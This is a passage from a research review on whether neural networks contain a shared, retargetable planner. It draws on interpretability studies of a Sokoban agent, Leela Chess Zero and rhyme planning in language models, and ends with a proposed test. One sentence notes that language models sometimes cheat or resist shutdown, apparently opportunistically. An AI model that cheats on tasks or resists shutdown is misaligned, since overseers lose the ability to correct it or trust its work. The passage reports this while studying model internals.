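Vendrov agrees that general ways of producing heuristics make learned search more likely, but notes that recursion does so only in recurrent networks. In a transformer, a planner that called itself within a single forward pass would need another copy of itself in later layers, which would remove much of the advantage of recursion. A transformer avoids this limit when it generates text, because it runs all its layers again for every token.

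It is also unclear what counts as search. Defining it as listing possible actions and evaluating each one excludes most efficient methods, such as binary search, which discards half the options at every step, and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single candidate. A definition broad enough to cover all of these methods gives researchers little idea of what to look for in a network. Oliver Sourbut objects that even johnswentworth's definition seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without considering alternatives. Researchers can at least test for retargetability by changing the goal and checking whether the plan changes to match.

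Language models might also be capable without a central planner. In *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, niplav describes them as huge collections of short computations that are stored in superposition and can use one another's outputs as inputs. In this account, another short computation selects which ones to run. In niplav's experience, models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to construct a better plan. When they cheat or resist being shut down, they seem to be acting opportunistically rather than following a larger plan.

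Several replies accept most of this description but dispute what follows from it. Enough shallow circuits can implement any program, and written reasoning connects many of them in sequence. niplav suspects this connection is narrow because one token carries only about ten bits, but later positions can also use attention to read internal states from earlier ones. niplav concedes that long chains of reasoning might make the argument moot. The evidence is also behavioural, and a general planner that works badly could behave much like a collection of shallow circuits.

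### Why a world model doesn't locate a planner

The *Agent-Structure Problem*, as described on LessWrong, is whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that may seem to show that they must. The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained.

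The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of each P with an error of at most

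√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08 when n = 101 and about 0.008 when n = 10,001. An agent that can achieve very long sequences of goals must therefore encode an accurate model of its environment in its policy, even if it often fails.

In the proof, an experimenter extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose an action opens a door with unknown probability P. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can satisfy either by opening the door at most k times in 100 attempts or by opening it more than k times. The agent's first action reveals which option it is pursuing. If its choice switches when k is around 30, P is around 0.3.

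Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't.

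However, the method uses only the agent's choices, not its internal activity. It would extract the same model from a network with a single planner, a network with a separate copy of the planner for every goal, and a giant look-up table, provided all three made the same choices. The theorem therefore doesn't show which parts of a network hold the model, or whether those parts can be separated from the rest. Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It does support the claim that tasks in one environment share information, because the same transition probabilities matter to all of them.

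### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have to look inside networks for evidence of an actual planner. One of the clearest cases is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board. It is recurrent and has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid of values that matches the squares of the board. The network runs three rounds of computation for each move.

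In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next arrive. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Taken together over all the squares, their predictions formed connected routes, which the network extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The network also appeared to revise routes that were blocked. The predictions improved when the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network extra computation.

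They then tested whether the network follows these plans. In levels designed to have a short and a long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector pointing towards the long route to one other square. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
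|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design constructs its plans. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high value on a square means a box or the player will move right from there.

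Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5. Early in the computation, the network activates "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target. Small sets of weights called plan-extension kernels then spread the activation forwards from square 1 to square 2 and backwards from square 4 to square 3, which completes the path. If square 4 is a wall, it produces a negative value, which the same kernels spread back along the path until the plan disappears. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

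To test the path channels, the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from the previous move but let them respond to the current board. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the researchers did the same to the other 37 channels. When they did it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random, the rate still fell by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

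Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its planner is retargetable within Sokoban, because the same channels and kernels find routes for any arrangement of boxes, walls and targets. Some of this generality comes from the architecture, which applies the same weights at every square. But the kind of goal never changes, and the interventions on routes edited the plan rather than the goal. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent of this type that plays Mini PacMan, but that agent was a separate network, so the result doesn't show that one planner can serve two games.

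### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board, rather than one for each token of a text. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent replies.

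Activation patching showed that the network stores important information on the square where the third move ends. Replacing the activity there in layer 10 with activity from a slightly altered board reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

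One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. They think the piece heads probably also serve simpler purposes. If so, look-ahead reuses general knowledge of how pieces move.

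They examined only one line of play for each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In puzzles with two almost equally good first moves, disrupting the square of one option's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other option.

Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker signs for the seventh. The layer-12 head responded to similar patterns of squares whether they occurred at moves one to three or three to five, so the network seems to reuse this head at different depths. But the head mattered most when the position would soon lead to checkmate, while a different head in the same layer was more active in other positions. Even within one game, look-ahead seems to depend partly on specialised heads. Cruz could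 not determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can also run such a procedure correctly but not use the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network found the right move in a middle layer but chose a different one at the end. The tests used by Jenner and colleagues indicated that look-ahead was working normally in these positions. The late layers favoured safer moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of them.

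### Planned words in language models

Language models can choose a word before they write the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote that line. Changing this feature changed both the last word of the line and the words before it. The experiment replaced only the goal and left the rest of the model unchanged, but every goal was a word at the end of a line, so it did not test whether the model uses the same procedure for other tasks.

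In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in more than one task, testing five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word later, from backward planning, in which it also causes the model to prepare a suitable context for that word.

In one task, models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activations by five helped models that had failed. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the features for the planned word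 act partly through features that select the article. The models used similar features to choose between "is" and "are" before a number.

Couplets gave a different result. The larger models rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and inserted features for another sound, these models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models apparently generated most of the second line before they retrieved the rhyming sound from the first.

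Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities and no unified mechanism. They think a model learns to plan for a particular task when doing so reduces its training error enough. The tasks that did involve backward planning had a similar structure, in which features for a planned word activate features that prepare for it. The features for the planned word weren't specific to planning, so the tasks may share only the model's ordinary representations of words. The study covers one family of fairly small models, and planning increased with size, so larger models could have a more unified mechanism.

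Models also differ in where they hold a planned rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on the information there. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of that model's ability to carry the rhyme to the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word at the end of the first line.

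*What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models on rhyming and question answering, where the planned word is the answer. In both tasks, steering towards a different word changed the word and the text before it. This shows that the same experimental method works on two tasks, but the models could still use different components for each. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for planning in small models on rhymes, code and cooking, and could locate it only for rhymes. The method needs distinct groups of features for the possible plans, and these existed only for rhymes, so the models could be planning in the other two domains in a way that the method can't detect.

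### A test for a shared planner

None of these studies switched a network between unrelated tasks and showed that the same parts did the planning in both. A direct test would need one network that can plan in two such tasks, such as finding a route on a map and scheduling a set of chores. A shared planner should meet three conditions:

1. The same components construct the plan in both tasks.
2. Replacing only the representation of the goal produces a plan for the new goal.
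3. Removing the components harms planning in both tasks but leaves simpler behaviour intact.

To test the first condition, researchers would have to track how the plan forms, as they did in Sokoban, because components that both tasks depend on might only process the prompt.

For the second condition, the new goal should come from a prompt with a different map. Suppose one prompt asks for a route to the station on map A, and another asks for a route to the harbour on map B, which also has a station. If transplanting the activity that represents the goal from the first prompt into the second produces the correct route to the station on map B, the model must have worked out that route during the second run, because the first run did not include map B. The same components should also respond to a new goal in the scheduling task. Filter heads pass a similar test, but they only select an item from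 a list.

Testing the third condition requires simpler problems with the same kinds of input, such as naming a neighbouring place on the map. If removing the components lowers accuracy on four-step problems from 80% to 30% in both tasks, but on one-step problems only from 95% to 93%, they probably contribute to planning and not just to general processing. The drop in accuracy should also increase with the number of steps, since longer plans require more search.

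In a test for a shared search procedure, a language model would have to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, it could list and compare options in the text, and each pass through the network might do only a small part of the search.

A network could fail the test and still have a shared planner, because the planner could have backup copies or be spread over mixtures of neurons. Researchers should also try to read the plan from the network's activity, not just its final answer, because later layers can override a correct plan, as they do in Leela.
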